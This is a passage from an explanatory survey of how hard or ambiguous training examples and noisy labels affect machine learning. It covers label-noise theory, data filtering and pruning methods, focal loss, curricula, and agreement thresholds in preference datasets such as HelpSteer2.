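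However, finding the boundary with the fewest errors is computationally intractable for large datasets, so practical algorithms use substitutes. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov analyzed the voted perceptron, which was then common in language processing. It shifts its boundary after each mistake, then takes a vote among all the boundaries it has used. If the hard cases lie far from the true boundary, each unlucky flip causes a large shift. In a simplified model of the algorithm, the resulting bias stays constant as the dataset grows. They suggest removing as many hard cases as possible from the training data. Disagreements with a second annotator would expose about half of them.

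In the 2014 experiment, hard words lay both near the boundary and far from it. Their labels were not purely random, since any one annotator had, by the paper's estimate, a 66% to 71% chance of giving a hard word its majority label. The words therefore fit neither worst-case pattern, but hard case bias still appeared, and the two features explain why.

### What the hard words revealed about the features

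With the hard words included, the model relied more on LSA and less on WordNet. Its precision on easy old words (the share of words it labeled old that were old) rose from 84% to 92.1%, but its recall (the share of old words it found) fell from 53.3% to 42.2%. For every 100 easy old words, it mislabeled about 4 new words as old, down from about 10.

Rare word senses caused much of this change. In a text that mentioned an observation deck, WordNet linked "deck" to the earlier word "buy" because "deck" can mean a packet of illegal drugs and "buy" can mean to bribe. Most annotators saw no such connection and called the word new. From cases like this, the model learned to discount a high WordNet score without support from LSA. But the same combination occurs when a rare sense is the right one. WordNet correctly linked "stall" to "market", but LSA missed the link because "stall" was mostly a verb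 in its training text. LSA also missed the link between "wife" and "partner", because partners in the *Wall Street Journal* are usually business partners.

The two features could identify a rare sense but not whether it fitted the context. The researchers tried using the second-highest WordNet score, reasoning that an appropriate sense should match several earlier words, but accuracy did not improve. Dropping the hard words recovered some easy ones like "stall" but also produced more false links like the one for "deck". A model that could use context might have learned from the hard words when to rely on WordNet. Current language models do use context, so the result is weak evidence about them.

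### How much a hard example can teach

Statistical theory gives a reason to keep hard examples. Logistic regression, the standard model for choices between two answers, sets the probability of answer 1 at p = σ(θ·x), where x is the list of features and θ the list of their weights. Atkinson and Woods (2015), in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, give the Fisher information that one labeled example provides about the weights as

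I(x) = p(1 − p) x xᵀ.

The outer product x xᵀ lists the product of every pair of features, and it determines which weights the example is informative about. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the label. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so if the outer products are equal, one label at p = 0.5 gives about as much information as 25 labels at p = 0.99. The doctor's borderline patients were informative for much the same reason.

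The best data include examples away from p = 0.5. With one feature, the log-odds are θ₀ + θ₁x, so every example at p = 0.5 has the same x. From these examples alone, we can estimate where the curve crosses one half but not how steeply it rises. To estimate the intercept θ₀ and the slope θ₁ together as precisely as possible, half the examples should have p = 0.176 and half p = 0.824. Atkinson and Woods suggest keeping p between 0.15 and 0.85 as a general guide for an informative experiment.

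Choosing examples that are too easy also requires more extra labels than choosing examples that are too hard. In one of Atkinson and Woods's calculations, an experimenter assumes a slope that is a quarter of its true value and chooses the best examples for that slope. Their probabilities are about 0.2% and 99.8%, and the experiment is only 5.7% as efficient as the best one, so it needs about 17 times as many labels. If the assumed slope is four times too steep, the probabilities are about 40% and 60%, and the efficiency is 42%.

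With two features, the boundary is a line, and cases near its opposite ends help determine its direction. In another of their examples, 59% of the labels in the best experiment are at exactly p = 0.5.

The hard and very hard words had between 3 and 16 votes out of 20, or 15% to 80%, which is almost the whole range that Atkinson and Woods recommend. These words make up 46% of the data and, if each word's vote share were its true probability, would account for 82% of the total of p(1 − p). By this theory, a filter that removed them would discard most of the information, yet in the experiment it slightly improved the model's accuracy on easy words.

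### When wrong labels do no harm

Labels near p = 0.5 are also the ones most often wrong, but Ahfock and McLachlan (2021) prove in *Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification* that, under certain conditions, these errors do not cancel the labels' advantage.

Suppose a scan leaves a 70% chance that a lesion is malignant, and a labeler calls such lesions malignant 70% of the time, independently of the truth. The labeler is wrong for 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of these lesions, but the features and labels have exactly the same joint distribution as the features and the truth. Any method that learns only from features and labels therefore does equally well, on average, with the labeler's labels as with the true ones. Ahfock and McLachlan produced labels this way for a simulated dataset of 500 examples, and 24% of the labels were wrong without any loss of information.

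Several votes on each case can be worth more than the truth, because a 4–3 vote among doctors indicates that a lesion is a close call and a biopsy result does not. The calculation allows for a group that misjudges the probability. For each case, the group's shared probability is a random draw centered on the true p, and a number α determines how tightly the draws cluster around it. The votes of m labelers then have the right average, mp, but their variance is (m + α) / (1 + α) times that of m independent draws from the true probability. The extra variance reduces the information by the same factor, so the votes are worth

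m(1 + α) / (m + α)

times as much as one set of true labels. For m = 5 and α = 10, this is 55/15, or about 3.7. As α grows, the factor approaches m. For a fixed α it can never exceed 1 + α, because the labelers on a case share the same misjudgment and adding more of them does not remove it.

Seven clinicians judged 76 videos of intestinal lesions as benign or malignant. Ahfock and McLachlan used these judgements to estimate α at about 5.5 (95% interval 3.3 to 11.7). By the formula, the seven votes are worth about 3.6 sets of true labels, with a range of 2.9 to 4.7 over that interval.

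A test on breast cancer data with simulated votes supported the direction of the result, but the effect was smaller. Logistic regression trained on 50 true labels misclassified 13.3% of the test cases. With five votes per case and α = 10, it misclassified 9.8%, and the votes were worth 1.75 sets of true labels instead of 3.7. The paper suggests that its estimate of the lowest achievable error rate may be too low, which would make the gain look smaller.

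The formula never gives a value below 1, so in this model votes are never worth less than the truth, even when α is close to 0. Ahfock and McLachlan acknowledge this as a limitation, since other researchers have found real labels that were worth less.

### Where the assumptions fail

The proof for logistic regression assumes that the model can express the true probabilities, which the two-feature word model could not do. For "deck", the WordNet score was high but most annotators still said "new", while "stall" had a similar pair of scores and the answer was "old". Labels that contradict the features like this pull the boundary away from where it works best for other words.

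The word experiment also replaced the votes with a single label per word, so a word with 12 votes for "old" got the same label as a word with 20. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyzes the effect of discarding the vote counts. If the model is correctly specified and learns from all m votes on each example, the variance of its estimated boundary direction falls in proportion to 1/m. With majority labels it falls only as 1/√m, because the majority is uncertain only when the probability p of a yes vote is within about 1/√m of one half, and few examples are that close. The model also becomes overconfident, because it learns how often a majority votes yes instead of how often a person does.

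If the model is wrong, the ranking reverses, because the variance with all the votes stops falling as labelers are added, while the variance with majority labels continues to fall as 1/√m. Majority voting, a choice filter that drops the minority's votes, was therefore defensible for the word model. It also loses little when most examples are close to coin flips.

Traps break a different assumption, that the average vote equals the true probability. If the right answer is nearly certain from the evidence but a misleading feature leads 70% of labelers to the wrong one, a model trained on all the votes learns a probability of 30% for the right answer. Using the majority of five votes is worse, because that majority is right only 16% of the time. If 70% of labelers avoid the trap, the majority is right 84% of the time. Majority voting therefore helps only when labelers are more likely than not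 to choose the right answer, and it is impossible to tell from the votes alone whether they are.

Errors do tend to fall on hard examples, as the proof requires, but that alone does not make them harmless. Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021), in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, trained models of varying quality and used their predictions as noisy labels. On 10,000 small photographs, these labels were slightly closer to human labels than random flips were. At the lowest noise level, with error rates matched, their average distance from the human labels was 0.180, compared with 0.207 for random flips (0 means identical).

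Learning from these labels tended to be harder than learning from labels with the same number of random errors when the task had two classes, but easier when it had more. Noise also did more damage when one class was rare and when the model had no pretraining. Gu and colleagues corrected labels instead of removing examples. They trained a model to predict the right label from information about the labeler, such as accuracy on examples with known answers, and this improved the final classifiers.

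### Checking labels with a classifier

Two popular choice filters use a classifier to look for wrong labels without having anyone judge the examples again.

Confident learning splits the data into parts. For each part, it trains a model on the other parts and records the probability the model gives each class for every example in the held-out part, so no model scores an example it was trained on. Each class's threshold is the average probability of that class among the examples labeled with it. An example is suspect if the probability of some other class exceeds that class's threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for "grammatical" and 0.6 for "ungrammatical". A sentence labeled "grammatical" is then suspect if the model gives "ungrammatical" a probability of 0.65, but a sentence labeled "ungrammatical" is suspect only if the probability of "grammatical" exceeds 0.9.

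Dataset cartography trains one model on all the data and records, after every pass, the probability the model assigns to each example's given label. An example counts as easy to learn if this probability is high and stable, and as ambiguous if it varies widely. If the probability stays low, the label may be wrong, or, as with a high loss, the situation may only be hard.

In *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models*, Shevchenko and Bruches (2026) compared the two methods on three Russian datasets: forum posts labeled by emotion, sentences labeled by acceptability, and sentence pairs labeled by whether the first implies the second. They removed the suspect examples, retrained a BERT-family language model, and compared it with a model trained after removing the same number of examples at random. The scores are macro-averaged F1, which combines precision and recall and gives every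 class equal weight.

| Dataset | Method | Removed | No filter | Filtered | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion (49,123 examples) | Confident learning | 3.75% | 0.9353 | 0.9320 | 0.9325 |
| | Cartography | 9.28% | 0.9353 | 0.9260 | 0.9237 |
| Acceptability (8,524) | Confident learning | 18.38% | 0.6635 | 0.6262 | 0.6096 |
| | Cartography | 14.48% | 0.6635 | 0.6438 | 0.6297 |
| Implication (2,337) | Confident learning | 35.47% | 0.6444 | 0.6578 | 0.5230 |
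| | Cartography | 10.95% | 0.6444 | 0.6441 | 0.5851 |

Filtering beat random removal in five of the six comparisons, so the methods tended to remove less useful examples. According to the paper's abstract, it did so in all six, but confident learning scored 0.0005 below random removal on the emotion data. Filtering beat keeping all the data only once, by 0.0134, when confident learning removed more than a third of the implication data.

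That result is tentative because each number comes from a single training run. After random removal of the same share, the model scored 0.5230, close to guessing for two classes, and removing even 11% at random lowered the score by 0.059. Unlucky runs may explain part of these large drops, in which case the advantage of filtering over random removal is smaller than it looks. Shevchenko and Bruches did not check by hand whether the suspect labels were wrong.

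Confident learning removed 1,567 examples from the acceptability data, and 1,289 of them had the label "unacceptable", although most sentences in the dataset were acceptable. Errors of meaning and syntax were the most common faults in the removed sentences. Some of these labels may have been correct judgments of subtle faults that the model could not detect. If so, the filter removed examples that could have taught the model to detect them, which would help explain why the score fell.

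### Modeling the labelers

Item response models keep every example and estimate how much to trust each vote. Even the simplest version, in which a labeler is right with probability σ(ability − difficulty), can overturn a majority vote. For example, two labelers with ability 2 might say "wolf" for an item of difficulty 0, while three with ability 0.5 say "dog". On such items, the first two are right 88% of the time and the other three 62% of the time. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the log-odds of "wolf" are 2 × 2 − 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, a probability of 92%.

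Richer versions add a minimum chance of guessing right and a discrimination parameter, which multiplies the difference between the labeler's ability and the item's difficulty. An item with high discrimination sharply separates able labelers from weak ones. Nobody needs to know the right answers in advance. Wullschleger and colleagues start from the majority vote, estimate abilities and difficulties as if it were correct, update the probable answers, and repeat.

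The method can recover correct minority votes on a trap if the people who avoid it have also done well on other items. It fails if the trap misleads able labelers as often as weak ones. The model cannot represent a trap that misleads mainly able labelers, because discrimination is always positive. The method would then choose the wrong answer and lower its ability estimates for the people who were right. Wullschleger and colleagues warn of a similar bias against labelers with valid minority views.

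An item response model recovered the correct labels better than any competing method on four of six datasets with known answers. Its gains over majority voting were sometimes substantial, with F1 rising from 0.812 to 0.846 on photographs of animals that resemble each other and from 0.889 to 0.918 on film reviews. On those four datasets, it beat the best competing method by at most about 0.003. One strong competitor was the Dawid–Skene model from 1979, which estimates how often each labeler confuses one class with another but ignores the difficulty of individual items.

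Better labels did not reliably produce better classifiers. Wullschleger and colleagues trained classifiers with several methods designed for crowdsourced labels, and none significantly beat majority labels on both F1 and calibration. Calibration measures whether a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. On the animal photographs, a classifier trained on majority labels scored 0.798 and one trained on the true labels scored 0.909. The best item response method, which held back items whose difficulty exceeded the classifier's current estimated ability, reached 0.825. Three others, which adjusted the labeler model while the classifier trained, scored between 0.777 and 0.784.

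## Curricula, hard-example mining and pruning in image recognition

Item response models keep every label and adjust how much each one counts. Researchers in image recognition have more often changed which examples a network trains on, but they have adopted opposite rules. Curriculum learning starts with easy images, while object detectors learn mostly from hard ones. Researchers developed both practices before 2020, on networks that are small by current standards. According to theory from 2025 and 2026, much of the disagreement comes from differences in the amount of data and the accuracy of the labels.

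### Easy images first

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made curriculum learning prominent in 2009. In a curriculum, a scoring function ranks the training examples from easy to hard, and a pacing function sets how many of the easiest ones the network trains on at each stage. Most curricula end with the full dataset, so they delay the hard examples without dropping them.

Self-paced learning, which Kumar, Packer and Koller proposed in 2010, ranks examples by the current loss of the model in training. It gives each example i a weight vᵢ of 0 or 1, and chooses the weights and the model together to minimize

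Σ vᵢLᵢ − λ Σ vᵢ,

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i. Including an example adds Lᵢ − λ to the total, so the best choice is to include exactly the examples with a loss below λ. At λ = 1, these are the examples whose recorded label has a probability above 37%, and at λ = 2, above 14%. The developer raises λ as training goes on. If λ stops rising early, the examples with the highest losses never enter, and the method becomes a permanent choice filter.

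Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 networks to test fixed curricula. They based each image's difficulty score on how often networks trained without that image predict its recorded label. They combined 180 pacing functions with three orders (easy first, hard first and random) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. In the random order, the training set also grew, but without regard to difficulty.

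The best of 180 schedules will beat an average run by luck alone, so Wu and colleagues did 540 ordinary training runs, divided them into 180 groups of three, and used the best group as their baseline. No order significantly beat this baseline, and the random order did as well as the other two. Networks also learned the images in much the same sequence whether the order was easy-first or random, which may be why the curriculum made so little difference.

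Curricula did help when training was short. Starting with easy images beat ordinary training when there were enough steps for about five passes through the data, and the advantage was larger when there were only enough for one. In the one-pass case, the random order also beat ordinary training, so part of the benefit came from repeating a smaller set of images, whatever their difficulty.

Curricula also helped when labels were wrong. Wu and colleagues shuffled 20% to 80% of the CIFAR-100 labels and recomputed the difficulty scores. Easy-first training did best by a large margin at every noise level. At 20% and 60% noise, the best schedules amounted to ignoring the noisy examples throughout training. The benefit therefore came from filtering out wrong labels, and the order of the remaining images may have contributed little.

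Shuffled labels are the easiest kind of error for such a filter to find, because they conflict with the labels on the other images. If most labelers make the same mistake, the wrong label agrees with those on the other images, and the filter scores the mislabeled image as easy.

### Hard examples in object detection

Object detectors locate and name the objects in a photograph. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) is about detectors that classify about 100,000 candidate boxes per image, nearly all of which contain only background.

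Suppose a detector assigns the correct label a probability of 99% for each of 100,000 background boxes, but only 10% for each of 100 boxes that contain objects. Each background box has a loss of about 0.01, for a total of about 1,000. Each object box has a loss of about 2.3, for a total of about 230. Most of the loss comes from boxes that the detector already classifies correctly.

Online hard-example mining deals with this by scoring every box by its loss, removing near-duplicates, and training only on the boxes with the highest losses. Lin and colleagues kept all the boxes but shrank the loss of the easy ones. Their focal loss is

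FL(p) = −(1 − p)^γ log p,

where p is the probability of the recorded label and γ sets the strength of the effect. At γ = 0, it is the ordinary loss. At γ = 2, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 0.1², or 1%, of its loss, and an example with p = 0.5 keeps 25%. In the invented image, the total for the background boxes falls from 1,005 to 0.1, while the total for the object boxes falls only from 230 to 187.

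On a standard detection benchmark, the focal loss achieved an average precision of 34.0 out of 100, compared with 31.1 for an ordinary loss that weighted the two classes differently. With a larger network, it scored 36.0, compared with 32.8 for the best version of hard-example mining. The focal loss is still in use. In 2025, Moturu and colleagues included it as one of the two losses that their weighting method can modify.

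Because p is the probability of the recorded label, a mislabeled example gets the most weight. For the earlier photograph, which a model considers 95% likely to show a cat, the label "dog" produces 58 times the loss of the label "cat" under the ordinary loss and about 21,000 times under the focal loss with γ = 2. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method does the opposite of a robust loss, which downweights examples with large errors because they may be outliers.

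Focal loss suits detection because easy boxes vastly outnumber hard ones and most labels are presumably right. A program labels each box by how much it overlaps an object that an annotator has outlined. Boxes with an overlap of at least 0.5 count as objects, and those with an overlap below 0.4 count as background. Training ignores the boxes in between, so even this detector drops some borderline cases, whose labels would depend on an arbitrary cutoff. But if an annotator overlooks a cyclist, the boxes around the cyclist count as background, and focal loss gives those wrong labels more weight as the detector gets better at recognizing cyclists.

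### Telling hard labels from wrong ones

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, looked for a score that would favor hard examples but not mislabeled ones. At each step, their program draws a large random batch and trains on the highest-scoring tenth. The ideal score is how much training on an example would improve predictions on held-out data, but measuring this directly would mean training on every candidate.

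Bayes' rule provides a shortcut. If D is the data used so far and H the held-out data, then

log P(labels in H | D, example) − log P(labels in H | D) = L(example | D) − L(example | D, H),

where L is the loss on the example's recorded label. An example therefore improves predictions on the held-out data exactly as much as the held-out data improve the prediction of its label. To save computation, Mindermann and colleagues replaced the last term with the loss of a small model trained only on H. The resulting score is the reducible holdout loss:

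score = loss of the current model − loss of the held-out model.

An image that the current model has already learned has a low loss, so its score is low. A randomly mislabeled image has a high loss under both the current model and the held-out model, and the two losses roughly cancel, so its score is also low. A correctly labeled image that the current model has not yet learned can score higher. If the current model gives the label a probability of 10% and the held-out model gives it 70%, the score is 2.30 − 0.36 = 1.94, and the program selects the image.

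The table gives the final accuracy of four selection rules. CINIC-10 is a larger set of small photographs, and Clothing-1M contains more than a million pictures of clothes with labels from the web. In the rows marked "noisy", Mindermann and colleagues replaced 10% of the labels at random.

| Dataset | Random order | Highest loss | Lowest held-out loss | Highest reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
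| CIFAR-10 | 87% | 90% | 60% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, noisy | 85% | 28% | 62% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54% | 42% | 43% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, noisy | 50% | 4% | 43% | 60% |
| CINIC-10 | 80% | 36% | 60% | 83% |
| CINIC-10, noisy | 78% | 16% | 64% | 82% |
| Clothing-1M | 70% | 65% | 48% | 72% |

Choosing the images with the highest losses worked slightly better than random order on clean CIFAR-10 but failed badly with noisy labels. With 10% of labels wrong and a tenth of each batch selected, mislabeled images could fill nearly the whole selection. Choosing the images with the lowest held-out losses, an "easy only" rule, was hardly affected by noise but did worse than random order in every case, because it kept selecting images the network had already learned.

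On Clothing-1M, selecting images by reducible loss matched the best accuracy of random order in 18 times fewer steps, averaged over several kinds of network. The saving in computation is smaller because the method has overheads, which *No Train No Gain* (2023) lists: training the held-out model, running it once over the training set, and scoring the candidates in every batch. With ten candidates for each selected image, scoring alone takes about 3.3 times as much computation as the training step. Mindermann and colleagues counted all these overheads for one network and found that the method still used 2.7 times less computation than random order.

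The held-out model can be much weaker than the network being trained. The one for Clothing-1M was only 62% accurate. But it needs labels whose errors differ from those in the training data. Suppose 70% of labelers give the same wrong answer to a misleading image, and the held-out labels come from the same people. The held-out model will then give the wrong label a probability of about 70% and the right one 30%. If the current model still gives both labels equal probability, the wrong label scores 0.69 − 0.36 = 0.33, while the right label scores 0.69 − 1.20 = −0.51. The program would select the wrong labels first and treat the right ones as noise.

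### When hard examples are worth keeping

Unlike methods like these, which choose examples during training, pruning chooses them once beforehand and discards the rest. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) developed a theory of pruning using a perceptron, a simple classifier. Each example is a list x of N random numbers, and a "teacher" with weights T labels it by the sign of T·x. A "student" perceptron has to recover the direction of T from P labeled examples.

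The difficulty score is the margin, y(T·x), where y is the label, +1 or −1. A small margin means a hard example. Since all labels are correct, the margin is the example's distance from the teacher's boundary, so pruning by it is a situation filter. Sorscher and colleagues found that the best rule depends on the ratio of examples to dimensions, P/N. It is better to keep the hard examples when data are abundant and the easy ones when data are scarce.

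A student that simply adds up the examples, reversing the sign of those labeled −1, shows why easy examples are better when data are scarce. Each example moves the sum in the teacher's direction by its margin and also adds random noise in all the other directions. The noise is about the same size for every example, so large margins give a better ratio of signal to noise. If the developer keeps a share p of the data with an average margin m, the ratio is

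√(pP/N) × m.

Dohmatob (2026) proves in *Hard Way, The Only Way* that keeping the easiest 54% of examples is the best selection when there are far more dimensions than examples and the score is perfect. This raises √p × m from 0.80 with all the data to 0.90, whereas keeping the hardest 54% lowers it to 0.26. The gain in accuracy is small. With 100 times as many dimensions as examples, the student's error rate is 47.1% on the easiest 54%, 47.5% on all the data and 49.2% on the hardest 54%. If the score is uninformative, using all the data is best.

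With abundant data, the student soon learns the approximate direction. All the directions that are still plausible then give the same label to an example far from the boundary, so that label adds almost no information. Labels near the boundary still help distinguish between the remaining directions. In Sorscher and colleagues' theory, error on random data falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples. If the developer prunes a larger fraction as the original dataset grows, error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept.

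This requires an accurate score. In practice, a developer computes margins from a partly trained "probe" model, whose boundary lies at some angle to the teacher's, so examples near the probe's boundary may be far from the teacher's. If the angle is 10°, the probe misclassifies about 5.6% of examples, and keeping less than 24% of a large dataset brings no further benefit. At 20°, the probe misclassifies 11%, and the limit is 46%.

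Dohmatob proves that when data are abundant, the best selection contains only about 2N examples, all in a thin band close to the boundary but not right at it. For N = 40 and P = 4,000, this means keeping 80 examples and discarding 98% of the data. The paper's formulas give an error rate of about 0.23% after pruning, compared with 2.4% with all the data.

Much of this improvement depends on the training method. Dohmatob's student minimizes squared error, which penalizes any output other than exactly +1 or −1, even when an easy example is placed far on the correct side. These penalties disturb the estimated direction. A thin band removes the problem because all its examples have nearly the same margin. By the formula in the proof, 80 examples from a thin band at a margin of about 1 would give an error rate of only 0.38%, even though they are easier than about two-thirds of the data.

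Similar margins therefore account for most of the improvement, and closeness to the boundary for the rest. The theorem also assumes that every label is correct and that the pruning score is computed from the true boundary, which the student is being trained to find.

### Pruning ImageNet

Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on real images. On CIFAR-10, keeping easy images worked better when the original dataset was small, and keeping hard ones worked better when it was large, as the theory predicts. They then compared ten difficulty scores on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, by keeping the hardest images under each score. The table shows how often the correct class was among the network's five best guesses. Training on all the data gave 90.8%.

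| Score | 90% kept | 80% kept | 70% kept | 60% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 89.8 | 89.9 | 89.1 | 88.2 |
| Memorization | 90.2 | 90.7 | 89.8 | 89.0 |
| EL2N (20 models) | 90.3 | 89.7 | 90.4 | 88.7 |
| Ensemble uncertainty | 90.4 | 90.3 | 89.3 | 89.4 |
| Self-supervised prototypes | 90.2 | 90.5 | 89.5 | 88.5 |
| Influence (maximum) | 90.6 | 89.8 | 88.7 | 88.1 |

Memorization measures how much training on an image raises the probability that a network predicts its recorded label. EL2N measures the distance between a briefly trained network's predictions and the recorded label. Both scores depend on the label, so pruning with them is a choice filter that favors surprising labels. The prototype score uses no labels. It groups images by their representations in a network trained without labels, and counts an image as hard if it is far from the center of its group.

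Pruning by any of the scores, at any level, never beat training on the full dataset. Pruning with the best scores removed 20% of the images with almost no loss of accuracy. When 60% of the images were kept, the best score gave accuracy 1.2 points higher than random selection but 1.5 points lower than the full dataset. Accuracy varies by about half a point in either direction when the same network is retrained, so many of the differences between scores may be due to chance. ImageNet's creators had already filtered out uninformative images, which leaves less to gain from pruning.

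Pretrained networks tolerated much heavier data pruning. When Sorscher and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, it was at least as accurate with 10% of CIFAR-10 as with all of it. Most developers now start from pretrained models, so this result is probably closer to current practice than those in the ImageNet table.

### Wrong labels near the boundary

Sorscher and colleagues' theory assumes correct labels. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) allow the labels to come from an imperfect labeler, whose decision boundary lies at an angle to the true one. They prove that, with abundant data and an excellent pruning score, it is best to keep the hardest examples if the labeler is excellent and the easiest if the labeler is poor.

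For example, a labeler whose boundary is tilted 20° from the true one mislabels 11% of all examples, but the errors cluster near the true boundary. At a margin of 0.1, 39% of the labels are wrong, compared with 0.3% at a margin of 1. The errors also lean in the same direction, so near-boundary cases systematically mislead this labeler. A developer who keeps only the hardest examples therefore keeps the labels that are most often wrong.

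Dohmatob and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by having one model both label the images and choose which to keep. Keeping the easy examples worked better when that model had been trained on 160,000 images, but when it had been trained on 1.2 million, keeping the hard ones worked better and came close to training on the true labels. In their simulations, keeping only the hardest examples helped only when data were abundant and labels accurate; otherwise, it was best to keep everything.

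The theory also covers a choice filter, which keeps an example only if a checker agrees with its label. A perfect checker would keep the 61% of labels that are right at a margin of 0.1 and remove the rest, so the developer could keep hard examples even from a poor labeler.

In experiments with artificial label noise, the effect of pruning depended heavily on whether the easiest or hardest examples were discarded first. *Data Pruning* (2026) ranked examples by EL2N and by how often a network forgets them during training. When the noise was strong, discarding the lowest-scoring examples made accuracy collapse, because the mislabeled images had the highest scores and stayed in the data. Discarding the highest-scoring examples instead improved accuracy at first. On CIFAR-10 and a set of handwritten digits, using EL2N this way worked about as well as using a ranking based on which labels were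 actually wrong. At the most extreme pruning levels, random selection beat both scores, which suggests that a very small dataset needs a mixture of easy and hard examples.

Moturu and colleagues avoid choosing a direction in advance. Their method, LiLAW, keeps every example and learns how much weight to give to easy, moderate and hard ones. If s is the model's score for the recorded label and m its highest score for any label, the weight is

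σ(αs − m) + σ(m − βs) + exp(−(δs − m)² / 2).

The three terms are mainly for easy, hard and moderate examples, respectively. After each training step, the program adjusts α, β and δ to reduce the weighted loss on a small validation batch. When all three parameters are at their minimum of 1, the photograph that is 95% likely to show a cat gets a weight of 2 with the label "cat" and 1.67 with the label "dog". This weighting is a mild choice filter that never removes an example completely.

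Moturu and colleagues report consistent gains in accuracy on general and medical images, especially at high noise levels. The validation labels can be noisy too, so the method is practical where nobody has checked any labels. However, their theoretical analysis assumes, roughly, that the correct label is more common than any particular wrong one. This assumption fails for images that most labelers mislabel in the same way. The validation labels would then contain the same mistake, and a model that repeated it would score higher.

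### Rare classes and groups

Average accuracy can hide what a filter does to rare cases. Forouzesh and Thiran's median-loss cut, for example, kept only 3% of the hardest correct examples from small classes. Every score that Sorscher and colleagues tested on ImageNet made class sizes more unequal, whether they discarded easy images or hard ones, and only random pruning did not. Scores were nearly all low in some classes and nearly all high in others, so a single threshold removed a much larger share of some classes than of others.

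They therefore guaranteed each class at least half of the images it would have had under equal pruning. The results in the ImageNet table include this safeguard, and accuracy was lower without it. When they kept 80% of the data, accuracy on individual classes stayed close to what it was after training on the full dataset, though it fell very slightly in the classes that were already the least accurate.

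In a broader comparison that included accuracy on the worst class and the gap between the best and worst classes, *DRoP* (2024) found that leading pruning methods made these disparities considerably worse. The paper also cites an earlier finding that the weakest classes improved when pruning with EL2N kept 80% to 90% of the data. This is probably because weak classes contain many high-error images, so discarding a few easy images raises those classes' share of the data. Heavier pruning can leave too few images of other classes.

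Selecting by reducible holdout loss can underrepresent rare classes. Mindermann and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-100 in which 20 classes kept all their images and the other 80 kept only 6%. Selecting by highest loss favored the rare classes, while selecting by reducible loss picked them somewhat less often than random selection did. The model trained on held-out data had seen few examples of these classes and predicted them poorly, so their labels looked unlearnable.

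This is a reasonable choice for average accuracy. The 80 rare classes make up about 19% of the images, so losing ten percentage points of accuracy on each of them lowers the average by only about 1.9 points if the test data have the same mix. A developer who cares about the rare classes would need to measure them separately.

A minimum size for each class protects only the groups that the labels identify. If most of the dresses pictured in a wedding-dress class are white, a filter can meet the minimum while removing nearly all the red ones. Mindermann and colleagues suggest training the held-out model on data in which the groups are balanced. The model would then predict the labels of rare groups better, and the score would select more of their examples. However, the developer has to know which groups to balance.

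## Preference data on which labelers disagree

Unlike most photographs, preference pairs often have no correct label, because two people can choose opposite responses and both be right about what they want. Developers nevertheless tend to treat disagreement over a pair as label noise. Some drop the pair, and others replace the votes with a single label. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes the second approach as the more common way to combine labels in general.

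### Agreement thresholds in public datasets

HelpSteer2 is a public dataset that the chipmaker Nvidia released for training reward models. It contains about 10,000 prompts, each with two responses. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people rate the helpfulness of each response on a five-point scale. If the ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated the response. The team kept the three ratings that agreed most, and dropped the prompt if the ratings of either response still differed by more than two points. This last rule removed about 10% of the samples. Across all stages, the team and its contractor excluded about half of all ratings. The team acknowledges that ratings can differ because of personal preference as well as misunderstanding, and chose the two-point threshold as a compromise between noise and lost data.

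Labelers also compared the two responses directly, from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) again kept the three closest votes and dropped the pair if they spanned more than two points. For example, a pair with votes of −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be dropped because the three closest, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. This removed 10% of the pairs. They then rounded each pair's average vote to a whole number and dropped the 22% of pairs where the result was zero, such as a pair with votes of −1, −1 and 1. About 70% of the pairs remained.

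Together, these rules keep a pair only if all the retained votes favor the same response. If the retained votes favor different responses but lie within two points of each other, they must all be −1 or 1, so their average rounds to zero and the pair is dropped. The discarded votes may still disagree with the retained ones. If five labelers vote −3, −3, 1, 2 and 2, the rules keep the last three and record a preference of 2, although two of the five strongly preferred the other response. The first step is therefore a choice filter, and the later steps are situation filters. Agreement rose from κ = 0.489 to 0.878, but much of that rise is automatic because the rules select votes that agree.

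Nvidia applied the same rules to a dataset more than four times as large. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain that a wide spread in ratings suggests the task was "overly subjective" or that labelers missed something important. They published the pairs whose ratings averaged zero but did not train reward models on them.

A developer can also filter by the strength of a single labeler's preference. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes a 2022 paper in which the AI company Anthropic excluded ties and comparisons where the labeler expressed only the weakest available preference. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a social chatbot with millions of users, reports keeping only high-consensus examples of when the chatbot should generate an image, because the task is subjective.

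### Why labelers disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the votes that such rules hide. With help from the datasets' creators, they released the individual votes for HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. The HelpSteer2 release includes the pairs that the published version had dropped, and MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four labelers each. They called a pair diverging if labelers disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were diverging, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2.

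They then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, grouped into four classes. The percentages add up to more than 100 because disagreement over a pair can have several causes.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
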